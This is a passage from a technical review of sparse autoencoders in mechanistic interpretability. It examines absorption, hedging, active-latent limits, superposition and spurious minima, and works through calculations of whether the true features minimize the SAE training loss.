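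To measure how common absorption is, they counted words for which the probe found the right letter, the letter's own latents did not fire, and one other latent containing part of the letter's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. By this measure, absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per input. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained on other models. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption, in which the letter's latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the letter's direction.

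Peng and colleagues report a different trend with SAE size in their two text-embedding models. They tested three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), and recovery at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, the largest they trained. In some cases, recovery of a parent fell and then rose as the SAEs grew. This may not conflict with the result from Chanin and colleagues, because Peng and colleagues count a feature as recovered if some latent fires on largely the right inputs, and a latent for S could pass that test without firing on "short". Peng and colleagues also chose their sparsity limits with recovery in mind, whereas Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs with a wide range of sparsity levels.

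None of these experiments can compare the loss of a trained SAE with that of the true dictionary, because nobody knows the model's true features. The probe shows that the activations contain a direction for S, and removing that direction shows that the model uses it. But the model might store "short" as a single direction that already includes some of the S direction, much as GPT-2 might have a dedicated feature for Einstein. Latent 1085 would then be correct, and it would be a mistake to expect a separate feature for S to fire on that word. Either way, anyone who relied on latent 6510 to detect words that start with S would miss "short".

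## Fewer latents, or fewer active latents, than the data need

In most of the cases so far, the wrong dictionary had the lower loss because of the sparsity penalty. But an SAE with too few latents, or with too low a limit on how many can be active at once, has to leave something out of its reconstructions. A wrong dictionary can then have the lower reconstruction error too, so removing the penalty doesn't help.

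Most SAEs trained on language models probably have too few latents, since even very wide ones seem to miss features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for one feature takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, and they call this hedging.

### One latent for a parent and its child

This example reuses the parent f₁ and child f₂ from the absorption experiment, where the activation is f₁ on 20% of inputs and f₁ + f₂ on 5%, but the SAE now has only one latent and no sparsity penalty.

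We would like the latent to point along the parent feature f₁, with no component along the child. The squared error (without the factor ½) is then 0 when the parent fires alone and 1 when both fire, which averages 0.050 over all inputs.

Now turn the latent towards f₂ by an angle θ. The best activation is the projection of the input onto the latent, and the average error becomes

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

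For a small angle, the first term grows with θ² while the second falls in proportion to θ, so a small turn always lowers the error. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05/0.20 = 0.5, at about 13°.

| Angle from the parent | Error, parent alone | Error, both fire | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 13.3° | 0.053 | 0.553 | 0.038 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 |

A one-layer encoder can produce these activations by using the latent's own direction as its weights, so the result holds for a real SAE as well as under exact coding. The tilt is much larger than the one shrinkage causes, because here the whole child is missing from the reconstruction.

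When Chanin and colleagues trained a single-latent SAE on such data, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. The calculation gives a ratio of 0.24, so training ended close to the minimum. The latent points in the wrong direction because the objective's minimum lies there. That direction is 13° from the parent, so the latent would still pass a strict matching threshold of 0.95.

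They also plotted the loss for every mixture of the two features, from pure parent to pure child. In one case the parent fired alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and in the other they swapped these rates. Both curves had a single minimum, between f₁ and f₁ + f₂. The formula above puts the minimum about 17° from the parent in the first case and 40° in the second.

Adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 (λ = 0.05 here) did not visibly change these minima. By the same kind of calculation, the penalty moves them by less than 0.2°, away from the parent. It can't prevent hedging here because the latent already fires whenever the child is present, so including part of the child doesn't make the latent fire more often.

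### Correlated features and the decoder bias

The features don't have to be nested. Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on data where f₂ could fire without f₁, and the result depended on how the two features were correlated.

When f₁ fired on 25% of inputs and f₂ fired independently on 20%, the latent pointed exactly along f₁. The learned decoder bias was 0.2f₂, the average amount of f₂ in the data. Without a bias, the best latent would have been about 32° away from f₁. As with the tilt that shrinkage causes, the bias removes any gain from mixing features that fire independently, but not from mixing correlated ones.

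In the next experiment, f₂ fired on 20% of inputs with f₁ and 10% of inputs without it. The latent included a positive component of f₂ at an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but Chanin and colleagues found no hedging at 0.1. They argue that a latent whose encoder includes f₂ also fires when f₂ appears alone, which increases the penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because the decoder can tilt toward f₂ even if the encoder does not. For a latent that fires only with f₁, the loss is lowest when its decoder direction is about 6° from f₁, even at the higher coefficient. Its cosine similarity with f₂ would then be only 0.1, so the hedging may have been too slight to notice.

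They then reversed the correlation, so that f₂ fired on 10% of inputs with f₁ and 20% without it. The latent gained a negative component of f₂, because the bias now supplied too much f₂ whenever f₁ fired and subtracting some of it improved the reconstruction. A stronger L1 penalty made no difference, since a negative encoder weight doesn't make the latent fire more often.

SAEs with two latents recovered both features, whether the correlation was positive or negative. This fits the earlier tilt formula, which gives a tilt of well under 0.1° for the positively correlated features at a penalty coefficient of 0.001. At such a small penalty, correlation does little harm when each feature has a latent, but much more when one has none.

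### Hedging in language models

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues copied trained SAEs and added 64 latents to each copy. They trained each original and its copy on the same 250 million further tokens, then compared the decoder directions of the latents the two shared. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the missing feature's component when a new latent learns that feature, so its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. As a baseline, they subtracted the change along 64 random directions.

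On Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but none of the SAEs was free of it. In one case, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent learned to fire on references to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets, so the two are plausibly parent and child.

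But random directions may be too weak a baseline. The new latents and the differences between two training runs probably both lie mostly in the directions in which the activations vary most, so some of the measured hedging could be ordinary variation between runs. The decline with width is better evidence than the failure to reach zero.

The size of the effect also depends on how common the missing features are. In the one-latent example, a single child accounted for the whole 5%. If a hundred children shared that 5% and never fired together, the best latent would be only about 1° from the parent. An SAE that misses only rare features should therefore hedge much less than one that misses a few common ones. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but this calculation suggests that it matters less when the missing features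 are rare.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can also have a latent for every feature but too low a limit on how many can be active. This applies mainly to TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which avoid shrinkage. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that reducing shrinkage does not by itself identify the true dictionary when inputs are correlated.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five orthogonal features, each firing on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents per input across a batch, so the limit can be fractional. With the limit set to the true L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features.

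The experimenters started a second SAE at the true features and set its limit to 1.8. Its latents moved away from those features, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other's features. When the experimenters made the correlations negative, the same latents gained a negative component of feature 0. The encoder also started at values that fit the true dictionary, so the movement is good evidence that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum at this limit.

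A limit below the true L0 forces the SAE to drop some activations, and BatchTopK drops the weakest. When it drops feature 0, the latents of correlated features can reduce the error by adding or subtracting a little of feature 0, just as they do when a feature has no latent. Mixing uncorrelated features does not reduce the error, which explains why features 1 to 4 did not mix with each other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the negative case especially harmful, because most pairs of topics in language rarely appear together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

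Their larger experiment had 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates from 34.5% down to 5%. They give the true L0 as 11. An SAE trained with an L0 limit of 11 recovered the features. With a limit of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

They then built a ground-truth SAE, gave it the same limit of 5, and compared the two on 100,000 inputs. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE. At limits of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the ground-truth SAE, although their latents hardly resembled the planted features.

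Researchers usually choose between SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the design that reconstructs better at the same L0. In this experiment, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than the true features did at every L0 below the true one, so researchers using this plot would reject a method that found exactly the right features.

### Whether better codes would close the gap

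The ground-truth SAE has no decoder bias, and its fixed encoder projects the input onto each planted direction. It might have done worse only because this setup makes poor use of its dictionary.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that when the latents are at right angles, a TopK code projects the input onto the space spanned by the selected latents. No other code using those latents gives a lower error. Each dropped feature of strength g adds g² to the error, so dropping the weakest activations in the batch gives the lowest total. These codes are therefore already optimal for the true decoder without a bias.

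A bias would reduce the true decoder's error, and the trained SAE can learn one. The stated firing rates add up to 9.9 features per input, slightly below the stated L0 of 11. If every feature fires at strength 1, a limit of 5 active latents leaves out 4.9 features per input, and each adds 1 to the error, which agrees with the reported error of 4.88. Under these assumptions, the best combination of bias and codes reduces the true decoder's error to about 3.4. The bias accounts for roughly the 16 most common features, and the latents represent only the rest.

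The comparison was somewhat unfair to the true dictionary, but correcting it doesn't change the result, because an error of 3.4 is still well above 2.73. The training objective fails under exact coding as well as in the SAE itself.

### An oracle for a quarter of the features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared trained SAEs with the planted features on a much larger scale. It used data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates activations from 16,384 overlapping features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Chanin built a "perfect oracle" with one latent for each of the 4,096 most common features and none for the other 12,288. The oracle receives the exact strengths of the features it represents, so interference can't distort its codes.

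Chanin used the oracle to test benchmarks and reported its benchmark scores but not its reconstruction error. It is therefore unknown whether the 35 trained SAEs of the same width reconstruct the data better or worse than the oracle does. (One benchmark, which measures how well an SAE can remove a spurious correlation, ranked the oracle below 11 of them. Chanin treats this as a fault in the benchmark, and it says nothing about the loss.)

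The structure of the data does show that the oracle is not the best dictionary of its size for reconstruction. Many of the features are nested in trees, and 6,784 of the 12,288 missing features are children of features that the oracle represents. Whenever one of these children fires, its parent's latent is also active. Turning the parent's decoder column slightly towards its missing children should therefore lower the error without changing the codes, as in the one-latent example. So some wrong dictionary has a lower error than the oracle at the same L0, though training may not find it.

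Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the correlations in these data. With stronger correlations, every kind of SAE they tested except the Matryoshka SAE explained more variance, but its latents became worse at detecting the planted features. They attribute this to latents that mix correlated features, which is what hedging predicts, although the change in detection was small.

### When the limit is too high

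In the experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained an SAE with a limit of 18 active latents. It learned many features correctly but mixed others. The cause must be different here, because the limit leaves room for every active feature. The ground-truth SAE therefore reconstructs each input exactly, and no dictionary can have a lower error. But the spare activations may let other dictionaries reach zero error too, which would give them the same loss as the true one. The mixing could come from such a tie or from training that stopped short of the minimum.

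Another of their experiments suggests that a limit that is too high does less lasting damage than one that is too low. They changed the limit gradually during training and kept it at 11 for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. An SAE that started with a limit of 20 still learned the correct features. One that started at 2 kept many incorrect ones, even though the true dictionary had the lowest possible error by the end. The low limit first made the wrong features optimal, which is an objective failure, and the SAE then stayed near them after they stopped being optimal, which is an optimization failure.

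An SAE with the right limit can still fail to recover features that overlap heavily. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Recovery was possible, since a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common.

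### Estimating the true L0

In a real language model the true L0 is unknown, and we can't infer it from reconstruction error, because the error generally keeps falling as the limit rises. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the decoder instead. If each latent represents a single feature, most latents should have almost no projection on a typical input, because their features are absent. Latents that mix many features will project more strongly, because at least one of those features is often present.

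Their method works as follows:

1. Train SAEs with a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, take a batch of inputs, subtract the decoder bias and project every input onto every latent's decoder direction.
3. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest and read off the value at position n times the batch size.
4. Choose the L0 at which this value is lowest.

n must be larger than any plausible L0. For example, a batch of 1,000 inputs and an SAE with 50 latents give 50,000 projections. If n = 18, the score is the 18,000th largest projection. With 11 features active per input, an SAE with the correct latents has only about 11,000 projections above zero, so its score is zero. Mixed latents have more positive projections and a higher score.

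In the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, but it was almost flat just above that value. The average cosine similarity between pairs of latents was also lowest at 11. Another sign was that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalties.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then applied the method to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near this L0 at sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can identify a known property of the text. Most published SAEs they looked at had an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low.

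The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging because the two measures are different. But the score is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for identifying the correct one. In one layer of Gemma, the minimum fell in a long, shallow stretch of the curve above an L0 of 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on the bend in the curve instead. In another layer, most projections were even closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group had much larger values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single limit is right for the whole SAE.

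They also tested the method on planted data only when the SAE had as many latents as there were features. A real SAE probably has far fewer latents than the model has features, so its latents may hedge at any L0. The L0 with the lowest score would then be the one at which the latents mix features least, and it need not equal the number of features active in the model.

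## Hundreds or thousands of overlapping features

In most of the small experiments so far, the planted features were at right angles, so a one-layer encoder could read each one without interference. Features in superposition overlap, so the encoder can't read them as cleanly, and superposition is probably the normal case in language models. When planted features are in superposition, SAEs often recover very little, even if the features fire independently and the SAE has enough latents for all of them. It is also harder to tell whether the objective or the training causes the failure.

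### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Levine's collection of open problems includes a detailed plan for an experiment on when SAEs recover planted features and when they merge them. Plascencia carried out part of it. His data have 256 features, grouped into 128 pairs, with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature fires on 1 input in 32, at a strength between 1 and 2. In a chosen share of the pairs, one feature is nested in the other and fires on only 1 input in 1,024. The SAEs use the usual L1 loss and have no decoder bias.

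He trained 200 SAEs, with 20 seeds in each of ten settings, and computed every update from all 262,144 training inputs. An SAE recovered the dictionary if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 SAEs did, and only 0.4% of features across all runs had such a latent. A latent counted as a merge if it lay very close to a positive combination of two features, and no latent met that criterion.

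The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, using codes 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. The table shows results for the SAEs with 256 latents on data where half the pairs were nested and about six features were active per input.

| λ | Median cosine of a feature with its closest latent | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
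| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |

For comparison, 256 random directions would give a median cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs did learn something about the features. Plascencia calls the result a diffuse phase.

Features that fire together can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the SAEs did just as badly when no pairs were nested and all features fired independently. The lack of merges is weak evidence against absorption, because nested features were so rare that merging them would have reduced the loss very little, and few latents resembled even a single feature. More latents helped somewhat; at λ = 0.001, doubling their number to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

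At λ = 0.003, the best setting in the table, Plascencia checked whether too little training or the use of full-batch updates explained the result. Doubling the number of updates from 200,000 to 400,000 raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. When he replaced the full-batch updates with the usual random batches, of 4,096 inputs each, the median cosine levelled off at 0.739 after about 60,000 steps, and the whole run was 64 times faster.

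This speed let him cover the whole planned grid of 165 settings with another 3,300 SAEs. None recovered all the features, though a third could not have because they had only 128 latents. There were again no merges. In the best setting, 4.6% of features had a match.

### The loss of the true codes

We need the loss of the true dictionary to tell which kind of failure this is. That loss is easy to calculate when the dictionary's latents have their true activations.

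With half the pairs nested, an average input has 6.06 active features with a mean strength of 1.5, so the true activations sum to 9.09. They reconstruct the input exactly, so the loss at λ = 0.001 is 0.0091, and exact coding can only lower it. Plascencia plots the training loss of his 512-latent SAEs for this setting but does not state its final value. Whether the true features minimize the loss under exact coding is therefore an open question, although anyone could make the comparison using the trained SAEs he released.

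The bound used earlier for nested features implies that no dictionary can have a loss below λ‖x‖ − λ²/2 on an input x. This bound averages just under 0.004 for these data, so it does not rule out a wrong dictionary with a lower loss than the true one.

The other calculation uses a dictionary unrelated to the features. It has 128 latents, two for each of 64 perpendicular axes, pointing in opposite directions. A one-layer encoder can project the input onto each latent and set negative results to zero, which allows any input to be reconstructed exactly. About 64 latents are active at a time, and their activations sum to about 23, so the loss is about 0.023. Under exact coding, the true dictionary has a much lower loss than this one.

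The trained SAEs were slightly more like the axes than the true codes. They reconstructed nearly everything, and with 256 latents they used 75 or more at a time, more than the number of dimensions. An SAE that relied on the sparsity of the data would need only about six active latents.

### Why one layer cannot produce the true codes

The figure of 0.0091 depends on codes that no one-layer encoder can produce for every input. The pentagon is an example of this limit with five features in a plane, and O'Neill and colleagues proved it in general.

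Suppose N features lie in M dimensions, with N larger than M, and any two can fire together. As in the pentagon, the weights of each feature's latent must then be at right angles to every other feature.

If all N latents satisfy this condition, multiplying the encoder's weights by the feature directions gives an N × N matrix that is nonzero on the diagonal and zero everywhere else. This matrix has rank N. But the weights and features have only M dimensions, so the rank can't exceed M, which is less than N. The N latents therefore can't all satisfy the condition. The ReLU doesn't change this, because a latent must have a positive output whenever its feature fires, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

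The theorem is about perfect codes for every possible input. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a single layer can identify the active features on most inputs. The theorem doesn't show how large the errors are or whether they change which dictionary has the lowest loss.

To measure the errors, they planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They fixed the decoder at the true dictionary, trained only the encoder, and measured how well its codes correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Optimizing the code separately for each input scored highest. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, they trained encoders directly on the true codes, and the advantage of a hidden layer was slightly greater.

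A poor encoder can also harm the dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on the small data set, both the deeper encoder and classical sparse coding learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the shallower encoder did. Some of sparse coding's advantage may come from the data, because about half the strengths were negative, as in the test by Song and colleagues. The comparison between the two encoders is fairer because both end in the same kind of activation function.

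### What this means for the 256 features

Plascencia's data have enough dimensions for a good sparse coding method. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, finding s active features out of m takes on the order of s·log(m/s) dimensions. That is about 23 for his half-nested data, which have 64 dimensions.

A one-layer encoder has a much harder time telling which features are active. Projecting an input onto an absent feature picks up random interference from the other features, with a typical size of 0.47. The weakest active features have a strength of only 1, and about 250 features are absent from each input, so some absent features will look active. A more negative bias can remove these false activations, but it also shrinks the real ones.

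At λ = 0.001, the dictionary of axes has a loss of 0.023 with a one-layer encoder. The true dictionary has a lower loss only if its own encoder adds less than 0.014 to its loss of 0.0091. That margin is 0.2% of the loss from reconstructing nothing, which is about 7. With so much interference, an encoder that projects onto the planted directions will add far more than that. Nobody has calculated the best one-layer encoder for the true dictionary, but it probably has a higher loss than the axes do. If so, this is an objective failure in the SAE's own loss, even though the true dictionary may be close to optimal under exact coding.

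The allowance for encoder errors grows with the penalty, because the axes need activations that sum to 23 instead of 9. It is about 2% at λ = 0.01, the largest penalty in Plascencia's grid, and 16% at λ = 0.1. Conjecture's early test recovered features best at coefficients between 0.03 and 0.3, though it had less overlap and may have scaled its loss differently. A larger penalty might therefore favour the planted features here too. The results so far don't clearly support this, since the match with the features improved up to λ = 0.003 and then got worse.

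### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has much more overlap, with 32 features per dimension. About 20 of its 3,200 features are active on each input, and they fire independently. In the simpler version, all features fire equally often and their strengths vary moderately around 1. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent in the BatchTopK SAE, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

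The true codes would reconstruct every input perfectly, but it isn't clear that any practical encoder could find them. Here s·log(m/s) is about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. The rule leaves out a constant factor, so this comparison shows only that the problem is near the limit of what efficient methods can solve. An exhaustive search would still find the true code, because no other set of 20 random directions could produce the same input.

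A one-layer encoder cannot find the full set of active features. Suppose we project an input onto all the planted directions and keep the 20 largest results. The interference has a typical size of 0.48, and with 3,180 inactive features, some will score higher than the active ones. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 selected features are active.

These poor codes still reconstruct the input fairly well, because a feature that looks active points in roughly the right direction. With one overall scaling factor, they explain about 72% of the variance. The same method explains about 64% when 3,200 random directions replace the planted features. The three SAEs that explained 67% therefore did only slightly better than random directions, and the planted features would have improved their reconstructions by only about five percentage points.

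This estimate suggests an optimization failure, because the true dictionary has the lower loss even with a simple encoder, and training the encoder could only reduce that loss. TopK's success shows that training can reach the planted features from a random start. The researchers suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for other solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models. In Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs, like the other designs, did nearly as well on standard tests with some weights frozen at random values as when fully trained.

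In the more realistic version of the data, features fire on anywhere from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The training objective itself may keep an SAE from learning the rarest features. Two of the most common features fire together on about 0.4% of inputs, over a thousand times as often as the rarest feature, which fires once in 316,000 inputs. By Till's argument, an SAE could lower its loss by dropping the rare feature and using its latent for the common pair. Even without such a swap, learning the rare feature would barely lower the loss.

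### How much training moves the latents

The same researchers found signs that SAEs on real language models can reconstruct well with little change to their initial latents. They trained a JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

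They then trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In 2,304 dimensions, there is almost no chance that any of these latents could move far enough to match a given feature. Yet the restricted JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one. They suggest that the encoder mostly learns to select well from a large set of nearly random directions.

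The loss that the model's true features would achieve is unknown, so this result doesn't show which failure occurred. It does show that an SAE can achieve most of the available reduction in loss without finding features. Only the last few percentage points of that reduction can depend on finding the right directions, as in the planted data.

### A stronger encoder that learns worse features

If the one-layer encoder is the problem, a stronger one should help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in SynthSAEBench with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time. At each step, the SAE finds the latent with the largest projection onto the part of the input not yet reconstructed, then subtracts its contribution. This lets the SAE account for overlap between a new latent and those it has already chosen.

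These SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five designs but some of the worst latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which have an ordinary one-layer encoder, had the best latents and poor reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the overlap by placing the same 16,384 features in spaces of 1,536 down to 256 dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their latents matched the planted features less well. Every other design explained less variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs use the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

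A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 random latents and picks 25 of them by matching pursuit, the same numbers as in the experiment. In 1,536 dimensions, those 25 would capture less than a fifth of an input's squared length. In 256 dimensions, they would capture well over half, because the same number of latents covers a smaller space more densely. A better method of choosing latents can take advantage of this density whether or not the latents represent features.

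The encoder can't fully explain these results, because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, and the L0 was below the true value of 34. The experiments on hedging showed that both conditions make the planted directions worse for reconstruction. Still, this experiment shows that improving the codes can fail to improve the dictionary, and may even make it worse.

Linear probes are further evidence that the encoder isn't the only limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the true labels. The probes had a mean F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of firings detected), compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, which a one-layer encoder can also do. With 768 dimensions and this amount of overlap,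 the SAE's encoder could therefore detect the common features much better than it did, but its training signal didn't lead it to the right weights.

### The theory of spurious minima

The best-developed theoretical argument that training gets stuck is in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025). They analyse SAEs without biases and include only reconstruction error in the loss, so any sparsity has to come from the activation function. They also assume that features fire independently and so rarely that inputs have, on average, at most one active feature. This lets them approximate the loss by ignoring all inputs with two or more active features.

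This last assumption is very restrictive. With n features, each may fire on at most 1/n of inputs. Even at that rate, the proven bound on the approximation error is as large as the worst squared error on any input, so it guarantees nothing. The approximation becomes reliable only when features are much rarer. Plascencia's features fire up to eight times as often as the assumption allows, and those in the simpler version of the 3,200-feature data fire 20 times as often. Tang and colleagues' own benchmark also exceeds the limit tenfold, with 1,000 features that each fire on 1% of inputs.

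Their first result is that if we fix which latents respond to which features, the simplified loss is convex in the decoder for a given encoder, and in the encoder for a given decoder. This means that when either half is fixed, the loss has no local minima above the lowest value. The loss isn't convex in both together, however, so training can reach a partial minimum, where neither half can improve while the other stays fixed. A better solution may exist elsewhere.

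Tang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the loss of an SAE whose encoder and decoder both use the planted directions. If no two features have a positive cosine similarity, the bound is zero, so the planted features minimize the loss. When features overlap, the bound is too loose to be of much use. For 1,000 features with a maximum similarity of 0.1, as in their benchmark, the bound is 10,000 times the loss of an SAE that reconstructs nothing.

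Even when the planted features have zero loss, other dictionaries may too. Tang and colleagues show an example with four planted features in which none of the learned directions match the planted ones. The dictionary of 64 axes also has zero loss, since it reconstructs every input exactly. An L1 penalty would usually break such ties, because the dictionaries use different total activations to reconstruct the same inputs.

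### Do the spurious minima trap training?

Tang and colleagues' main claim about training is that partial minima with mixed latents are very common. Their example has two perpendicular features of equal weight and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The first latent responds equally to both features, and the second never fires. The loss is 1, compared with 0 for the true solution, but changing only the first latent's encoder weights, or only the decoder, doesn't lower it.

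This trap is weaker than it seems. If we turn the first latent's encoder and decoder together towards one of the features, the loss stays at 1 until the latent represents only that feature. The loss stays high because the second latent is dead, so it gets no gradient and can't learn the other feature.

They then state a general theorem that such a partial minimum exists for every way of dividing the features among latents that an encoder can produce, as long as some latent responds to more than one feature. However, one step of the proof mistakenly replaces a feature's direction with a single number. The proof therefore shows only that rescaling the encoder's weights doesn't lower the loss, and changing their direction still might.

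The theorem fails for two perpendicular features if one has twice the weight of the other. Suppose a single latent responds to both. Given the decoder, the best encoder activates the latent in proportion to each feature's overlap with the decoder direction. Given those activations, the best decoder points closer to the heavier feature. Repeating the two steps aligns the latent fully with that feature, so no mixed partial minimum exists. The theorem holds in some cases, such as the example with equal weights, but it doesn't show that mixed partial minima always exist.

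There is better evidence that dead latents keep the training loss from falling further. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. Resetting dead latents during training lowered the final loss, so the run without resets had not reached the minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that training got stuck in poor local minima in SynthSAEBench, where some BatchTopK and Matryoshka latents hardly ever fired when the L0 was low.

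On Tang and colleagues' benchmark, the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered about 84% of the features, while the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. For the L1 SAE, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. The benchmark has only 1.3 features per dimension, so heavy overlap can't explain the failure. But the SAEs had 16 latents for every feature, and spare latents can give a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the true one under an L1 penalty. Without the true dictionary's losses, we can't tell whether the learned dictionaries had lower loss or training failed to find the true one.

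### Is absorption a trap or a lower loss?

Tang and colleagues also use their theory to explain absorption. In their example, a latent that should respond to all dog breeds responds to all except border collies, which activate their own latent. They prove that if an encoder can produce a latent that responds to all breeds, it can also produce this split. The proof scales down the general latent's weights until the breed with the weakest response no longer activates it, then adds a latent for that breed.

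This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training gets stuck in it. The link between absorption and partial minima depends on the general theorem, whose proof is faulty.

Their account is compatible with the earlier result that absorption lowers the loss, because the two concern different losses. A spurious minimum is by definition worse than the best solution, but only under the simplified loss. The earlier result is about the L1 loss, which absorption lowers on inputs where parent and child fire together. The simplified loss has no penalty and ignores every input with more than one active feature, including those inputs. In Tang and colleagues' example, the parent is just a name for the group of breeds, not a separate feature that fires alongside the child.

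Giving the border collie its own latent is an improvement even under their loss. Before the change, one latent has to approximate four directions. Afterwards it has to approximate only three, and the border collie's latent matches the fourth exactly. The two accounts agree that this arrangement is worse than having one latent per breed but better than having a single latent for all dogs.

Restarts or a better optimizer should remove absorption if it is a local minimum. But in the strictly nested toy case, the absorbed dictionary is the global minimum of the L1 loss, so better training would only produce absorption more reliably. A local minimum could still explain absorption in the toy experiment where the child feature sometimes fired alone, because there the true dictionary seems to have had the lower loss.

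## Losses changed to favour the planted features

When the true features don't minimize an SAE's training loss, the loss itself needs to change, and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Most of their evidence is that SAEs trained with the new losses recover planted features better or score better on a language model. Neither result shows that the true features minimize the new loss, but we can check this by hand in small examples.

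### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to prevent absorption, in which a parent's latent falls silent when its child fires. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. With an L1 penalty, its loss is

Σₘ ( ½‖x − Dₘzₘ‖² + λ‖zₘ‖₁ )

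where Dₘ and zₘ contain only the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen prefix lengths. Every prefix uses the same activations, so a latent can't be active in a short prefix and silent in a long one.

This example uses the parent f₁ and child f₂ from the absorption experiment, with two latents and prefixes of length 1 and 2. When the parent fires alone, the true and absorbed dictionaries have the same loss. When both features fire, the losses at λ = 0.1 are as follows.

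| Dictionary and code | First latent only | Both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 0.595 | 0.190 | 0.785 |
| Absorbed, parent's latent silent | 1.000 | 0.136 | 1.136 |
| Absorbed, best code | 0.646 | 0.238 | 0.884 |

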